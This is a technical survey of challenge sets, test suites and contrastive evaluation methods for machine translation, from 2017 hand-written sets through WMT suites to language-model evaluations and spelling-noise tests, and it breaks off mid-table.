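Winograd schemas are hand-written tests of common sense. Hector Levesque proposed them in 2011 and named them after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In one, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase "because it's too big". "It" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it refer to the suitcase. The reader has to know how objects fit inside each other to tell which is meant, because the grammar is the same in both versions. A French translator has to make the choice explicit, using "il" for the trophy ("trophée", masculine) and "elle" for the suitcase ("valise", feminine).

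In *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation*, Isabelle, Cherry and Foster (2017) pointed out this link between Winograd schemas and translation, but left such sentences out of their test. They included only sentences that contain all the information needed to translate them. They wanted to find out what the new neural translation systems had learned about language. Developers of earlier systems could usually tell which constructions caused trouble and why, but neural networks are much harder to inspect.

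### Where English and French diverge

The set has 108 short English sentences in 26 subcategories. The closest French translation of each sentence has a different structure from the English, so a word-for-word translation fails. Isabelle and colleagues call these structural differences "divergences" and sort them into three types.

Morpho-syntactic divergences arise because French word endings carry information that English leaves out. A French verb typically has more than 30 forms, while an English verb has four or five. In the test sentence "The repeated calls from his mother should have alerted us," the French verb has to be plural to agree with "calls", although the singular noun "mother" comes right before it.

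Lexico-syntactic divergences depend on particular words. For example, "John misses Mary" becomes "Mary manque à John", literally something like "Mary is lacking to John". The person who is missed becomes the subject of the French sentence. If a system keeps the English order and writes "John manque à Mary", the French is correct but means "Mary misses John".

Purely syntactic divergences involve a construction that only one of the languages has. In "The girl whom he was dancing with is rich", the preposition "with" is stranded at the end of its clause. French doesn't allow this, so the preposition has to go at the front of the clause, as in "La fille avec qui il dansait est riche".

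### How the set isolates one difficulty

Isabelle and colleagues chose words that occurred at least 100 times in the text used to train their own systems, so that unknown words would not cause failures. The two exceptions were "spilt", which occurred 58 times, and "guitared", a verb invented for the sentence "John guitared his way to San Francisco". The researchers also kept the sentences short to limit other sources of error.

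Each sentence comes with a yes-or-no question about the difficulty it tests, such as "Is the subject-verb agreement correct?", and a reference translation with the relevant words highlighted. Three bilingual native speakers of French answered the question for each system's translation. They saw the translations from all four systems together, in random order and without the systems' names. If a translation avoided the difficulty, for example by using an adjective where the test concerned an adverb, the judges abstained.

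The narrow questions made the judges' work easier. A judge who rates a whole translation on a five-point scale has to weigh a wrong ending against a clumsy word, and judges will weigh these differently. With the narrow questions, all three judges gave the same verdict on 89% of the translations. Agreement was lowest, at 81%, for the purely syntactic divergences.

The judges were told to ignore every error that the question did not ask about. This rule provides most of the control over what the test measures, but it also counts some bad translations as successes. The sentence "John believes Bill to be dishonest" tests whether a system can turn "Bill to be dishonest" into a French clause with "que". The neural system wrote "John croit que le projet de loi est malhonnête", which has the right structure but means that John believes the draft law is dishonest. Isabelle and colleagues had converted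 the training text to lower case, which probably explains why the system took the name for a parliamentary bill. The system also translated "tall" in "The woman was very tall" as "haute", a word for high buildings and mountains, and passed because the feminine ending was correct.

The success rates therefore overstate how many of the 108 sentences the systems translated well. They are better evidence of how well the systems handled each difficulty, which is what Isabelle and colleagues wanted to measure. The researchers recommended using the set alongside ordinary tests on randomly chosen text, since only those tests can predict how well a system will do on new material.

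### A gain that BLEU missed

Isabelle and colleagues tested two phrase-based systems, a neural system and Google Translate. A phrase-based system looks up translations for short runs of words and combines them, using statistics about which word sequences are common in the target language. The first three systems learned from the same 12.1 million pairs of English and French sentences, and one of the phrase-based systems also used a large amount of additional French text. Google had recently switched to a neural network, which was much larger than the one Isabelle and colleagues built and had 100 to 1,000 times as much training data.

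| | Phrase-based 1 | Phrase-based 2 | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-syntactic | 16% | 16% | 72% | 65% |
| Lexico-syntactic | 42% | 46% | 52% | 62% |
| Purely syntactic | 33% | 33% | 40% | 75% |
| All 108 sentences | 31% | 32% | 53% | 68% |
| BLEU on the WMT 2014 test set | 34.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 | not measured |

BLEU barely reflected the neural system's advantage. The extra French text raised the phrase-based system's BLEU score by 2.3 points but its success rate by only one point. The neural system's BLEU score was just 0.4 points higher than the second phrase-based system's, but its success rate was 21 points higher.

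The reference translation of one test sentence, "The cow and the hen must be fed", ends in "nourries". The neural system used "alimentées", a different verb with the correct feminine plural ending. If another system wrote "nourris", the right verb with a masculine ending, both translations would differ from the reference only in the last word. BLEU would give them the same score, although only the second contains a grammatical error.

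The 21 points probably exaggerate the neural system's overall advantage. Isabelle and colleagues chose some of the sentences because they knew from experience what phrase-based systems got wrong, but they had no such experience with neural ones. Neural systems of the time also deteriorated faster than phrase-based ones as sentences got longer, which a set of short sentences can't show. But the choice of sentences is unlikely to explain a rise from 16% to 72% on morpho-syntactic divergences between two systems with the same training data.

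In October 2016, before Google switched to neural translation, Isabelle and colleagues tested its older system on an early version of the set with 35 sentences. It got four right, two fewer than their first phrase-based system. Google's neural system, which they tested two months later, had a success rate of 68% on the full set.

### What the subcategories diagnose

The subcategory scores are more useful to a developer than the totals. The table gives some of them, based on the judges' majority verdict on each sentence.

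| Difficulty | Sentences | Phrase-based 1 | Neural | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across intervening nouns | 3 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Agreement with joined subjects ("the cow and the hen") | 12 | 17% | 92% | 75% |
| Agreement after verbs like "promise" | 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Argument switching ("misses") | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Manner of movement ("swim across") | 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
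| Common idioms | 6 | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| Stranded prepositions | 6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Middle voice ("Caviar is eaten with bread") | 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Isabelle and colleagues call the intervening nouns distractors, because a system might make the verb agree with "mother" instead of "calls". The phrase-based system made this mistake in all three sentences and the neural systems in none. The two neural systems differed just as clearly from each other on stranded prepositions. Linguists often cite this construction as an example of a long-distance dependency, since the preposition and its object can be far apart. Google's system handled all six sentences, which suggests that a neural network can learn such dependencies when it has enough data.

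The score on argument switching was 0%. Google translated "Mary sorely misses Jim" as "Mary manque cruellement à Jim", which means that Jim sorely misses Mary. The French is fluent, so a reader who knows no English would have no reason to suspect a mistake. All three test sentences use the verb "miss", however, so the score is strong evidence about that verb but weak evidence about argument switching in general.

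A score of 25% can also hide a complete failure. In "She asked her brother not to be arrogant", the adjective describes the brother, so it is masculine in French. In "She promised her brother not to be arrogant", it describes her and needs the feminine form "arrogante". All three systems used the masculine in both sentences, and again in the other two sentences of this subcategory, which also needed the feminine. They got one sentence right because the masculine happened to be correct there. The score would have been zero without the "asked" sentence and higher with more sentences like it, even though the systems were the same.

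Idioms were the main exception to the neural systems' advantage. The phrase-based system translated three of the six common idioms acceptably, Google's neural system translated two, and the smaller neural system translated none. A phrase-based system can store a whole idiom with its translation, and Isabelle and colleagues suggested that neural systems were worse at plain memorisation.

These figures don't measure how serious a failure is. French speakers usually express "Caviar is eaten with bread" as "Le caviar se mange avec du pain", and a literal passive would sound stiff but remain understandable. It still counts as much as a translation that reverses who misses whom. Most subcategories also have only three to six sentences, so one sentence changes a subcategory's score by 17 to 33 points.

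Isabelle and colleagues named two practical limits. Scoring needs native speakers, who had to answer 1,296 questions to score four systems on 108 sentences, so the method would not scale to a large set. Writing a set for another language pair needs someone who knows in detail how those languages differ. They hoped that programs would eventually do both jobs, and they released the judges' answers so that others could check automatic scoring against them.

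### The same languages in the other direction

A challenge set doesn't even work in the reverse direction. An English-French translator has to choose between "savoir" and "connaître" for "know", but a French-English translator can write "know" for both. Isabelle and Kuhn (2018) therefore wrote a new set of 506 French sentences for *A Challenge Set for French → English Machine Translation*. 199 of them test small grammatical words with many possible translations. For example, "en" is dropped when "un foulard en soie" becomes "a silk scarf", but it becomes "on" in "on weekdays" and "while" in "while working".

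They ran the set on Google Translate and DeepL in October 2017 and again in January 2018. Google's success rate rose from 63.6% to 66.2% and DeepL's from 76.5% to 77.5%. Google gained seven points on morpho-syntactic divergences but lost 3.5 on purely syntactic ones, while DeepL lost almost five on morpho-syntactic divergences despite its overall gain. An average over ordinary text would not have shown a developer that an update had made one part of the system worse.

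DeepL could now handle argument switching in this direction, getting four of the five sentences right in October and all five in January. Google got only two right in October and one in January. Fixed idioms, such as "entre chien et loup" (literally "between dog and wolf", meaning "at dusk"), remained difficult. Neither system translated more than 52% of the 25 fixed idioms correctly on either date.

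The larger set had weaker judging. Isabelle made the first round of 2,024 judgments, Kuhn checked them, and the two settled their disagreements by discussion. Some of the questions were also too narrow. For "Je le suppose", with the reference "I suppose so", one system wrote "I'm guessing". This is a reasonable translation, but it counted as a failure because nothing in it corresponds to the pronoun "le", whereas the 2017 judges could have abstained.

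### Test suites at WMT

WMT now runs a test-suite track every year in its main translation competition. Anyone can submit source texts with a plan for judging the translations. The organisers add these texts to the ordinary test set, send everything to the competing teams, and return the translations to the people who wrote the suites. In 2026 each participant could submit up to a million tokens, the word pieces that language models process. A suite's author gets translations from dozens of systems without running any of them, but still has to judge the translations.

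WMT justifies the track by pointing to the high quality of current translation. Some systems now score so well on generic test sets that the tests can't distinguish them from human translators, and an average score can hide a seriously misleading sentence. In *North Small Translate*, Cohere had people mark the errors that one strong system made on two of WMT's ordinary test sets. For widely used languages, the system nearly solved the 2024 set but made many more errors on the 2026 set, which WMT had made harder.

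### Partly automatic scoring

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) has addressed the scaling problem most directly, maintaining test suites for several language pairs for years. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) applied DFKI's English-Russian suite to the 42 systems in that year's WMT competition. The results cover 465 test items and 55 phenomena in 13 categories.

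Each item has a set of rules that a program uses to mark new translations as right or wrong. Some rules are regular expressions (patterns that match many variants of a phrase), and others are complete translations that linguists accepted or rejected in earlier years. If a new translation matches no rule, a linguist decides whether it is right.

At the start of the 2025 evaluation, the program left an average of 44.8% of each system's output for people to judge, which for 465 items and 42 systems would come to nearly 9,000 translations. This was partly because language models phrase things in more varied ways than older systems did, so stored answers match less often. Three annotators divided the work and discussed borderline cases, but no two of them judged the same translation independently, so there is no agreement figure to compare with the 89% from 2017.

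Manakhimova and colleagues also changed what counts as correct. Their judges still concentrate on the phenomenon being tested, but the whole translation must be accurate and fluent enough for a university course for professional translators. They reject some grammatical translations for following the English too closely. This stricter standard rules out translations like the dishonest draft law, which was accepted in 2017. It also weakens the control for a single phenomenon, since a translation can now fail because of something elsewhere in the sentence. Manakhimova and colleagues acknowledge that some items have other difficulties that obscure the intended one.

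### What systems still got wrong in 2025

The published comparison covers ten of the strongest systems, which passed 89.9% of the items on average. Three systems tied for first place at 93.1%. Google's Gemini passed 91.8%, six items fewer, but the difference is not statistically significant. The general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 both passed 89.5%. The table shows the hardest and easiest categories and two from the middle.

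| Category | Items | Average | Lowest system | Highest system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiword expressions, including idioms | 55 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 92.7% |
| Verb semantics | 7 | 81.4% | 42.9% | 100% |
| Verb valency (which objects and complements a verb takes) | 70 | 87.4% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| Coordination and ellipsis | 27 | 87.8% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Verb tense, aspect and mood | 94 | 92.3% | 87.2% | 94.7% |
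| Lexical ambiguity | 10 | 97.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

In 2017 every system failed on argument switching, but this time no category was too hard for all of them. Multiword expressions were the hardest, which fits the trouble early neural systems had with idioms. The verb semantics figures look dramatic because the category has only seven sentences, and the lowest score means that one system failed four of them.

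Some of the verb items resemble "swim across the river", which no system in 2017 could restructure for French. One is "They shuddered home under the hailstorm", where a verb for trembling also has to express movement. A good Russian translation from 2025 has the people trudging home through the hail, huddled against the cold. Other systems wrote the clumsier "they returned home trembling" in Russian. Sentences like "The skiers skied the trail clean of snow", where the verb phrase includes the result of the action, remained difficult.

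Many of the remaining errors come from distinctions that Russian requires but English doesn't mark. Russian verbs have separate forms for a completed action and for one that is in progress or repeated. In "The teacher handed out worksheets, but I didn't get one", both verbs should have the completed form. One translation used the other form for the first verb, which implied that the teacher was still handing out the worksheets or did so regularly and didn't fit the second clause. The systems also made word order errors, often keeping the English order even though Russian usually puts the most important information at the end of the sentence.

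The suite ranks systems differently from WMT's human evaluation of ordinary texts. Yandex's system tied for first on the suite but ranked eighth in the human evaluation, while Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked fifth on the suite and second in the human evaluation. Manakhimova and colleagues attribute the difference to the suite's focus on precision on difficult points in single sentences, whereas the human evaluation also covers natural style and coherence over a whole document. Challenge-set rankings are therefore a poor guide to which system most readers would prefer.

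### Newer suites

Few of the recent WMT suites cover grammar as broadly as the 2017 set. WMT published six test-suite papers in 2025. Apart from the English-Russian suite, they dealt with gender bias, Hindi legal texts, non-standard language, and the terminology of sport and of European economic law. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists eight test suites for 2026. The closest to the 2017 set is an English-Icelandic suite for syntactic divergence, and others cover Korean word forms and multiword expressions in several languages.

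One of the 2026 suites tests for problems that phrase-based systems did not have, including refusals to translate and invented or unrequested text. The year before, Manakhimova and colleagues found an example in which a system translated "Enjoy your meal" using a Russian verb form that nobody uses in that sense, then added a note wrongly calling it a common colloquial expression.

Researchers now also study idioms separately. Ármannsson, Hafsteinsson and colleagues (2024) built an English-Icelandic suite that uses the same phrases both as idioms and literally. A system that always chooses the idiomatic meaning fails the literal sentences, so the test avoids the problem with "asked" and "promised", where a fixed habit earned some credit. The suite scores translations by looking for keywords, which takes little effort but can miss a good translation that uses other words. Miró Maestre and Martínez-Murillo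 (2026) had four systems translate 235 Spanish multiword expressions from films by Pedro Almodóvar. They found that traditional automatic scores often disagreed with professional translators, so human judgment is still hard to replace for one of the most difficult categories.

Language models have made test sentences easier to write, and in 2026 WMT explicitly allowed their use for writing and scoring test suites. For *M-GATE* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted English sentences aimed at particular phenomena, and experts then reviewed and rewrote them. The resulting 100 items have a median length of 12 words and test translation into 29 languages. Twelve items have two or more sentences, so they can test difficulties that span sentences, such as a pronoun that refers back to an earlier sentence.

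Using the same source sentences for every language makes the scores comparable and avoids writing 29 separate sets. But an English sentence may be hard to translate into one language and easy to translate into another. "John misses Mary" is a hard test for French because "manquer" takes the person missed as its subject, but it would be an ordinary sentence to translate into a language that keeps the English order.

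## Translation tests generated by rule for one grammatical feature

Isabelle and colleagues needed experts to write each test sentence and native speakers to judge each translation. A program can do both when the test covers one grammatical feature that software can insert and detect.

In 2016 and 2017, researchers developed two ways to generate translation tests by rule, with each test targeting one grammatical feature. One changes the English source sentence and checks whether the translation changes to match. The other puts an error into a correct translation and checks whether the system gives the altered version a lower probability than the original.

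### Changing the source sentence

In *Evaluating the morphological competence of Machine Translation Systems*, Burlot and Yvon (2017) tested translation from English into Czech and Latvian, which use word endings and prefixes for much of what English expresses with separate words.

One test pair is "I am hungry" and "I am not hungry". Correct Czech translations are "mám hlad" and "nemám hlad", where the prefix "ne-" makes the verb negative. The scoring program finds the words that occur only in the second translation and looks them up in a morphological analyser, which lists the grammatical forms a word can have. Here it finds the negated verb "nemám", so the system passes. The system would fail if its translation lost the negation.

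The program ignores the rest of the sentence, much as the human judges of the 2017 challenge set did. It needs no reference translation and checks only the system's output, so it also works on commercial systems that provide nothing else.

To make the pairs, Burlot and Yvon collected English news sentences of at most 15 words. A program changed one feature of each sentence. For the simplest tests, it chose a word that it could change without changing any others. For example, it did not make the subject of a sentence plural, because the verb would have to change too. A language model scored how natural the sentences were. The program discarded the lowest-scoring third and drew 500 examples at random for each test. The full suite has 18,500 sentences in three groups.

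| Group | What changes in the English | What the translation must do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Noun number, pronoun number or gender, past or future tense, comparative, or negation | Show the matching change | 7 tests of 500 pairs |
| B | A pronoun becomes a noun phrase, one verb becomes two, or a preposition changes | Use forms that agree, or the case the preposition requires | 4 tests of 500 pairs |
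| C | Four related words in turn replace a noun, verb or adjective | Keep the same grammatical form throughout | 3 tests of 500 sets of five sentences |

In group B, for example, "I see him" becomes "I see a crazy researcher", and the Czech adjective and noun must both be in the accusative case. In group C, "I agree with the president" is repeated with "director", "minister", "driver" and "painter" in place of "president", and Czech requires the instrumental case for all five nouns.

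Burlot and Yvon measured consistency in group C with normalised entropy. If $p_k$ is the share of the five translations that use form $k$, then

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5} \sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

$H$ is 0 when all five translations use the same form and 1 when all five differ. If four use the instrumental and one uses another case, $H$ is about 0.31.

The table shows the Czech results for four of the nine systems. Two of the neural systems build words from pieces, so they can produce word forms that never occurred in training. One of these two systems also predicts grammatical tags.

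| System | BLEU | Group A | Group B | Group C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based baseline | not reported | 76.4% | 67.5% | 0.384 |
| Neural, whole words | not reported | 68.5% | 45.7% | 0.491 |
| Neural, word pieces (Edinburgh) | 23.06 | 87.7% | 89.5% | 0.178 |
| Neural, word pieces and tags (LIMSI) | 20.45 | 88.6% | 85.6% | 0.168 |

The whole-word system had a fixed vocabulary of 80,000 words and produced 12,016 unknown-word symbols across the test suite. The phrase-based baseline reproduced the added negation in 73.8% of pairs, compared with 94.2% for Edinburgh's system. This is a serious weakness because losing a negation reverses the meaning of a sentence.

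Edinburgh's system scored 2.6 BLEU points higher than LIMSI's, but LIMSI's did slightly better on six of the seven group A tests. None of these differences exceeds ten pairs out of 500, so the two systems were probably about equal on these features. Edinburgh's higher BLEU score must have come from something else, perhaps partly from better agreement, where its system led by four points.

Scores were lower for Latvian, which had less training data. The best system averaged 56.8% in group B and the phrase-based baseline 35.7%. Some of the failures may be scoring errors, because Burlot and Yvon had no ready-made Latvian analyser and built a dictionary from automatically tagged text.

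They also checked two of the Czech tests by hand. The program had made a bad source sentence in 3% of the past-tense pairs and 0.2% of the pairs that replace a pronoun with a noun phrase, and had given the wrong verdict in 2% and 4.6% respectively. These errors are too few to explain the large differences between types of system, but they could easily account for a difference of one or two points.

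Many of the sentences are grammatical but strange. The samples in Burlot and Yvon's appendix include "There are many tunnels on top of London" and one about a dinner that "will get and really begin promptly". Czech grammar still determines the right endings in such sentences, so the tests remain valid. But a system may fail because the input is unlike anything in its training data, even though it would handle the same feature correctly in an ordinary sentence.

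### Putting an error into the translation

Sennrich (2016), in *How Grammatical is Character-level Neural Machine Translation?*, kept the English source unchanged and altered the German translation. Each contrastive pair in his test set, LingEval97, consists of a human reference translation and a copy with one error.

The German reference translation of "that the plan will be approved" is "dass der Plan verabschiedet wird". A program replaces the singular verb "wird" with the plural "werden". Other rules change the gender of an article, replace the particle of a separable verb, add or delete a negation, or swap two letters in a name that did not occur in the training data. The program made about 97,000 pairs, each containing a reference translation and its altered version, from 22,191 sentences in WMT's English-German test sets.

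The scoring relies on how neural systems generate text. At each step, the system assigns a probability to every possible next token, so it can also compute the probability of a translation that someone else wrote. For a source $S$ and a translation $T$ made up of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the score is the average log-probability:

$$\text{score}(T \mid S) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid S, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

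If $T'$ is the copy with the error, the system passes when

$$\text{score}(T \mid S) > \text{score}(T' \mid S)$$

Accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and random guessing would give 50%.

Sennrich tested whether systems that read and write single characters produce grammatical sentences, as their BLEU scores on long sentences had suggested. He compared them with a system that uses word pieces. The BLEU scores on the 2016 test set were only 0.5 to 0.7 points apart, but the contrastive pairs showed clearer differences. The table gives accuracy in percent for the word-piece system and for the one that uses characters for both input and output.

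| Error in the German | Pairs | Word pieces | Characters | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong gender of article | 21,813 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 99.4 |
| Wrong number of verb | 35,105 | 93.4 | 91.5 | 99.8 |
| Wrong verb particle | 2,450 | 91.1 | 86.7 | 99.8 |
| Negation added | 22,760 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 99.9 |
| Negation deleted | 4,043 | 91.5 | 89.3 | 98.5 |
| Misspelt name | 3,490 | 96.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |

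The character system was better than the word-piece system at copying unfamiliar names but worse at agreement and at verbs whose parts are separated. Its disadvantage in agreement grew with the distance between subject and verb. When the two were adjacent, the character system scored 94.5% and the word-piece system 95.2%. When they were more than 15 words apart, the scores were 82.3% and 90.7%, probably because a character system has to keep track of the subject over many more steps.

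The human figures are estimates of the best possible score. For each category, Sennrich took 20 pairs that his best system had failed and had a person choose the correct version. The results suggest that at most 1.5% of the pairs in any category are faulty or undecidable.

Other researchers adopted the method to compare network designs. *Why Self-Attention?* (2018) used contrastive sets for subject-verb agreement and ambiguous words.

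### Pronouns by hand and by program

Hand-written and automatic test sets can be compared most closely on pronouns, because researchers have built one of each and scored both with contrastive pairs. As in the trophy and suitcase example, the French or German word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it refers to, and that noun is often in an earlier sentence.

Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, wrote 200 English-French pairs to test pronoun translation, in 50 blocks of four. In one block, the English speaker complains about flies and then says "Don't worry, I'll kill it for you." The English is the same in all four pairs, but the French translation of the complaint changes. If it uses "mouches" (flies, feminine), the pronoun should be "la". If it uses "moucherons" (gnats, masculine), the pronoun should be "le".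 The other two pairs deliberately mistranslate the flies as spiders and butterflies, and the pronoun must still match the French noun.

Two items in each block need the masculine and two need the feminine, so a system that ignores the preceding French sentence will make the same choice each time and score exactly 50%. This balance avoids the problem with "asked" and "promised" in the earlier challenge set.

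Bawden and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs to test word choice. For example, "steeper" should be translated into French as "cher" after a sentence about a price but as "raide" after one about tired feet.

In *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018), Müller, Rios and colleagues argued that hand-picked sets are too small for confident comparisons and reflect their authors' choices. In Bawden's set, for instance, the necessary information is always in the sentence immediately before, so a system can't score higher by using a longer context.

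Müller and colleagues built ContraPro, a set of 12,000 English-German items from film and television subtitles. Programs parsed the subtitles, matched English words with German ones and identified the noun that each pronoun refers to. The researchers kept an item only if both the pronouns and the nouns they refer to matched. They then sampled 4,000 items each for the German pronouns "er", "sie" and "es" (masculine, feminine and neuter). One item follows a mention of a bat, and the German word for "bat" is feminine. The reference translation begins "Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen" ("It could get tangled in your hair"), and the two wrong versions begin with "Er" and "Es".

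Müller and colleagues tested several of Bawden's designs, so the two studies' results can be shown side by side. Only comparisons within a column are fair, because the studies used different languages and training data, and random guessing gives 50% on the first set but 33% on the second.

| What the system uses | Hand-written set (French) | ContraPro (German) |
|---|---|---|
| Current sentence only | 50.0% | 44% |
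| Previous English sentence, encoded separately | 50.0% | 43% |
| Previous English and translated sentences, encoded separately | 49.5% | 52% |
| Both sentences joined and translated together | 63.5% | 53% |
| Previous sentence encoded separately, both translated together | 72.5% | 55% |

The same design scores highest on both sets, and neither set shows a benefit from adding the previous English sentence alone. Results for the third design differ between the sets. With 200 items, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, even before accounting for the fact that items in the same block are not independent. With 12,000 items, the margin is less than one point. ContraPro is therefore large enough to reliably detect the best design's further gain, to 60%, when its encoders shared some of their parameters.

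The best French system gained 22.5 points on the pronoun set but only 0.7 to 1.6 BLEU points on four genres of film subtitles.

The hand-written set gives better control because only the preceding translation changes within a block, so a score well above 50% is direct evidence that the system uses that translation. A ContraPro score, by contrast, combines several abilities. In 2,400 items the noun is in the same sentence as the pronoun, so a system needs no earlier sentences. In others, an intervening sentence contains another pronoun that reveals the gender.

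The frequency of each pronoun also affects the score. The German system without context got 85% of the "es" items right but only 17% of the "er" items, because "es" is the most common translation of "it" in the training data. Its accuracy rose to 67% when the noun was more than three sentences back, even though it had no access to that noun, because three-quarters of those items need "es". Müller and colleagues report results by pronoun and by distance, which are more informative than the total.

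### Choosing the right translation and producing it

All these contrastive sets share a weakness, which Sennrich acknowledged when he introduced the method. A system can give a correct sentence a higher probability than a faulty copy without being likely to produce either. It may pass a pair and still make the same error in its own translation, or fail the pair and translate correctly.

One of his examples is "Robert Lewandowski had the best opportunities in the first half." The human translator put the object first in German, and the character system gave a higher probability to the copy with a plural verb than to the original. The system's own translation put Lewandowski first and used the correct singular verb.

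Isabelle and colleagues avoided the problem by having people judge the systems' own translations. But Sennrich had already pointed out that other mistakes in a translation can make it impossible to judge the feature being tested. For another test sentence, the character system left out the verb, so nobody could have said whether it agreed with its subject. Sennrich also noted that some translation tools continue a sentence that a person has begun, so a system should be able to score wordings it would not have produced itself.

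Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, measured how misleading contrastive evaluation can be. They tested for two errors that translation systems almost never make: replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing") and using the genitive after German prepositions that require the dative. A good test should therefore give a score close to 100%.

They compared large translation systems with smaller ones trained to imitate the large systems' output. With human reference translations, the small systems scored 94.7% on "Ding" and 91.2% on the genitive. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that the systems make both errors fairly often.

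The cause was the wording of the references. For a sentence about a committee voting on an appointment, the human translator wrote "das Gremium" and "die Personalie", while the system used the more ordinary "der Ausschuss" and "die Ernennung". The system scored the human version at −3.61, the version with "Ding" at −2.34, and its own translation at −0.09. It assigned the human wording such a low probability that the comparison revealed little about how it translates.

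Vamvas and Sennrich therefore built new pairs from the output of commercial translation systems. Much of the apparent problem turned out to have come from the test. With the new pairs, the small systems' scores rose to 98.7% on "Ding" and 99.6% on the genitive. Their scores also rose from 78.3% to 93.9% on a real error, deleting the German prefix "un-".

Machine-made references often avoid the difficult construction, so the set for subject-verb agreement shrank from 31,978 pairs to 6,701. A strong 2019 system scored at least 99.8% on seven of the eight error types in the new set and 87.1% on the eighth, omitted clauses. Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-made pairs for predicting a system's output and human-made pairs for testing how it handles unusual wording.

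A more direct solution is to let the system translate and then look for the right word. Post and Junczys-Dowmunt (2023), in *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*, did this with ContraPro's sentences. Two systems with similar contrastive scores differed substantially when they had to produce the pronoun themselves. They did about equally well when the noun was in the same sentence, but not when it was in an earlier one. This is strong evidence for the objection, since the contrastive test missed a difference in the ability it was meant to measure. However, searching for a word also makes mistakes, because it fails good translations that need no pronoun and passes translations in which the pronoun refers to something else.

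### Use with language models

Contrastive scoring needs probabilities that many commercial systems do not provide, a limitation that *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) had already noted for online translators. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025) instead showed twelve language models pairs of French versions from Bawden's set and asked which version was correct. They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to choose by position. Llama 3.2, for example, scored 50% with one prompt because it almost always chose the same position.

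GPT-4o did best, with 97% on pronouns and 96% on word choice. The best systems from 2017 had scored 72.5% and 57%. These figures come from the half of the set that Ataee and colleagues kept for final testing. On the other half, GPT-4o scored 88% on pronouns with the same prompt, so its exact pronoun score means little. The prompt also included an instruction to find what the pronoun refers to, which people don't normally include when they ask for a translation. Without that instruction, GPT-4o scored between 88% and 92% on the half kept for final testing.

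Ataee and colleagues also had the models translate the sentences, but they did not check the pronouns. They scored the translations with general measures such as BLEU and COMET, which do not show how many pronouns were right. With reasoning, GPT-4o's BLEU score rose from 49 to 54, while its COMET score stayed at about 0.91.

Researchers can still use the original method on models they run themselves. Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, reported that EuroLLM 1.7B, a small open model, scored 83.1% on ContraPro when given one previous sentence. They used the test to find which attention heads help the model choose pronouns. Forcing one head to attend almost entirely to the German noun raised accuracy by 2.8 points, and training the head to do so raised it by 2.7. BLEU on ordinary subtitles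 barely changed, from 21.41 to 21.33. A hand-written set of 200 items would be too small for this work, since 2.7 points would be only five or six items.

These models are much older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores do not measure how well the best current systems translate.

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) returns to Burlot and Yvon's method of comparing translations of paired source sentences. It tests whether language models use context to choose between "la bibliotecaria" and "il bibliotecario", the Italian words for a female and a male librarian. A model gets credit only if it translates both sentences in a pair correctly, so one that always used the masculine would get no credit despite being right in half the sentences. The models scored considerably lower by this measure than on single sentences, and did no better than older systems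 built specifically for translation.

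## Spelling noise and character edits in translation

Tests with spelling errors change the source text but keep its meaning, so the translation should stay the same. A system whose output gets much worse is oversensitive. Burlot and Yvon did the opposite, changing the meaning of a source sentence and checking that the translation changed to match. Spelling tests are easy to make because a program can misspell any text without parsing it, and the existing reference translation still applies.

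The belief that neural translation fails on misspelt text comes largely from *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). The paper opens with an internet meme claiming that people can read words with jumbled letters as long as the first and last letters stay in place. Google Translate's English translation of the meme's German version began "After being stubbornly defiant, it is clear to kenie Rlloe". A German speaker who had never seen the meme translated it without trouble.

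### Synthetic noise and real mistakes

Belinkov and Bisk used four kinds of synthetic noise, meaning errors that a program makes by a fixed rule.

| Noise | What the program does to a word | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchanges two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last | nosie |
| Scrambled middle | Shuffles every letter except the first and last | nisoe |
| Full scramble | Shuffles every letter | iones |
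| Keyboard typo | Replaces one letter with one from an adjacent key | noide |

They also wanted natural noise, the mistakes that people really make. No collection of misspelt texts with translations existed, so they built lists of words and their recorded misspellings. The French list came from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history, the German one from Wikipedia and the writing of language learners, and the Czech one from essays by non-native speakers. A program then replaced every listed word in the test text with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. The German list had only 1,344 words, but they made up 40% of the German test text.

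Belinkov and Bisk tested three neural systems on translations of TED talks. Nematus splits words into pieces, and char2char reads single characters. charCNN builds a vector for each word by sliding filters along its letters, six letters at a time. The table gives BLEU scores for German to English.

| System | No noise | Swap | Full scramble | Keyboard typo | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
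| charCNN | 34.79 | 9.25 | 1.02 | 6.40 | 14.02 |
| char2char | 29.97 | 5.68 | 0.28 | 2.96 | 12.68 |
| Nematus | 34.22 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 10.68 |

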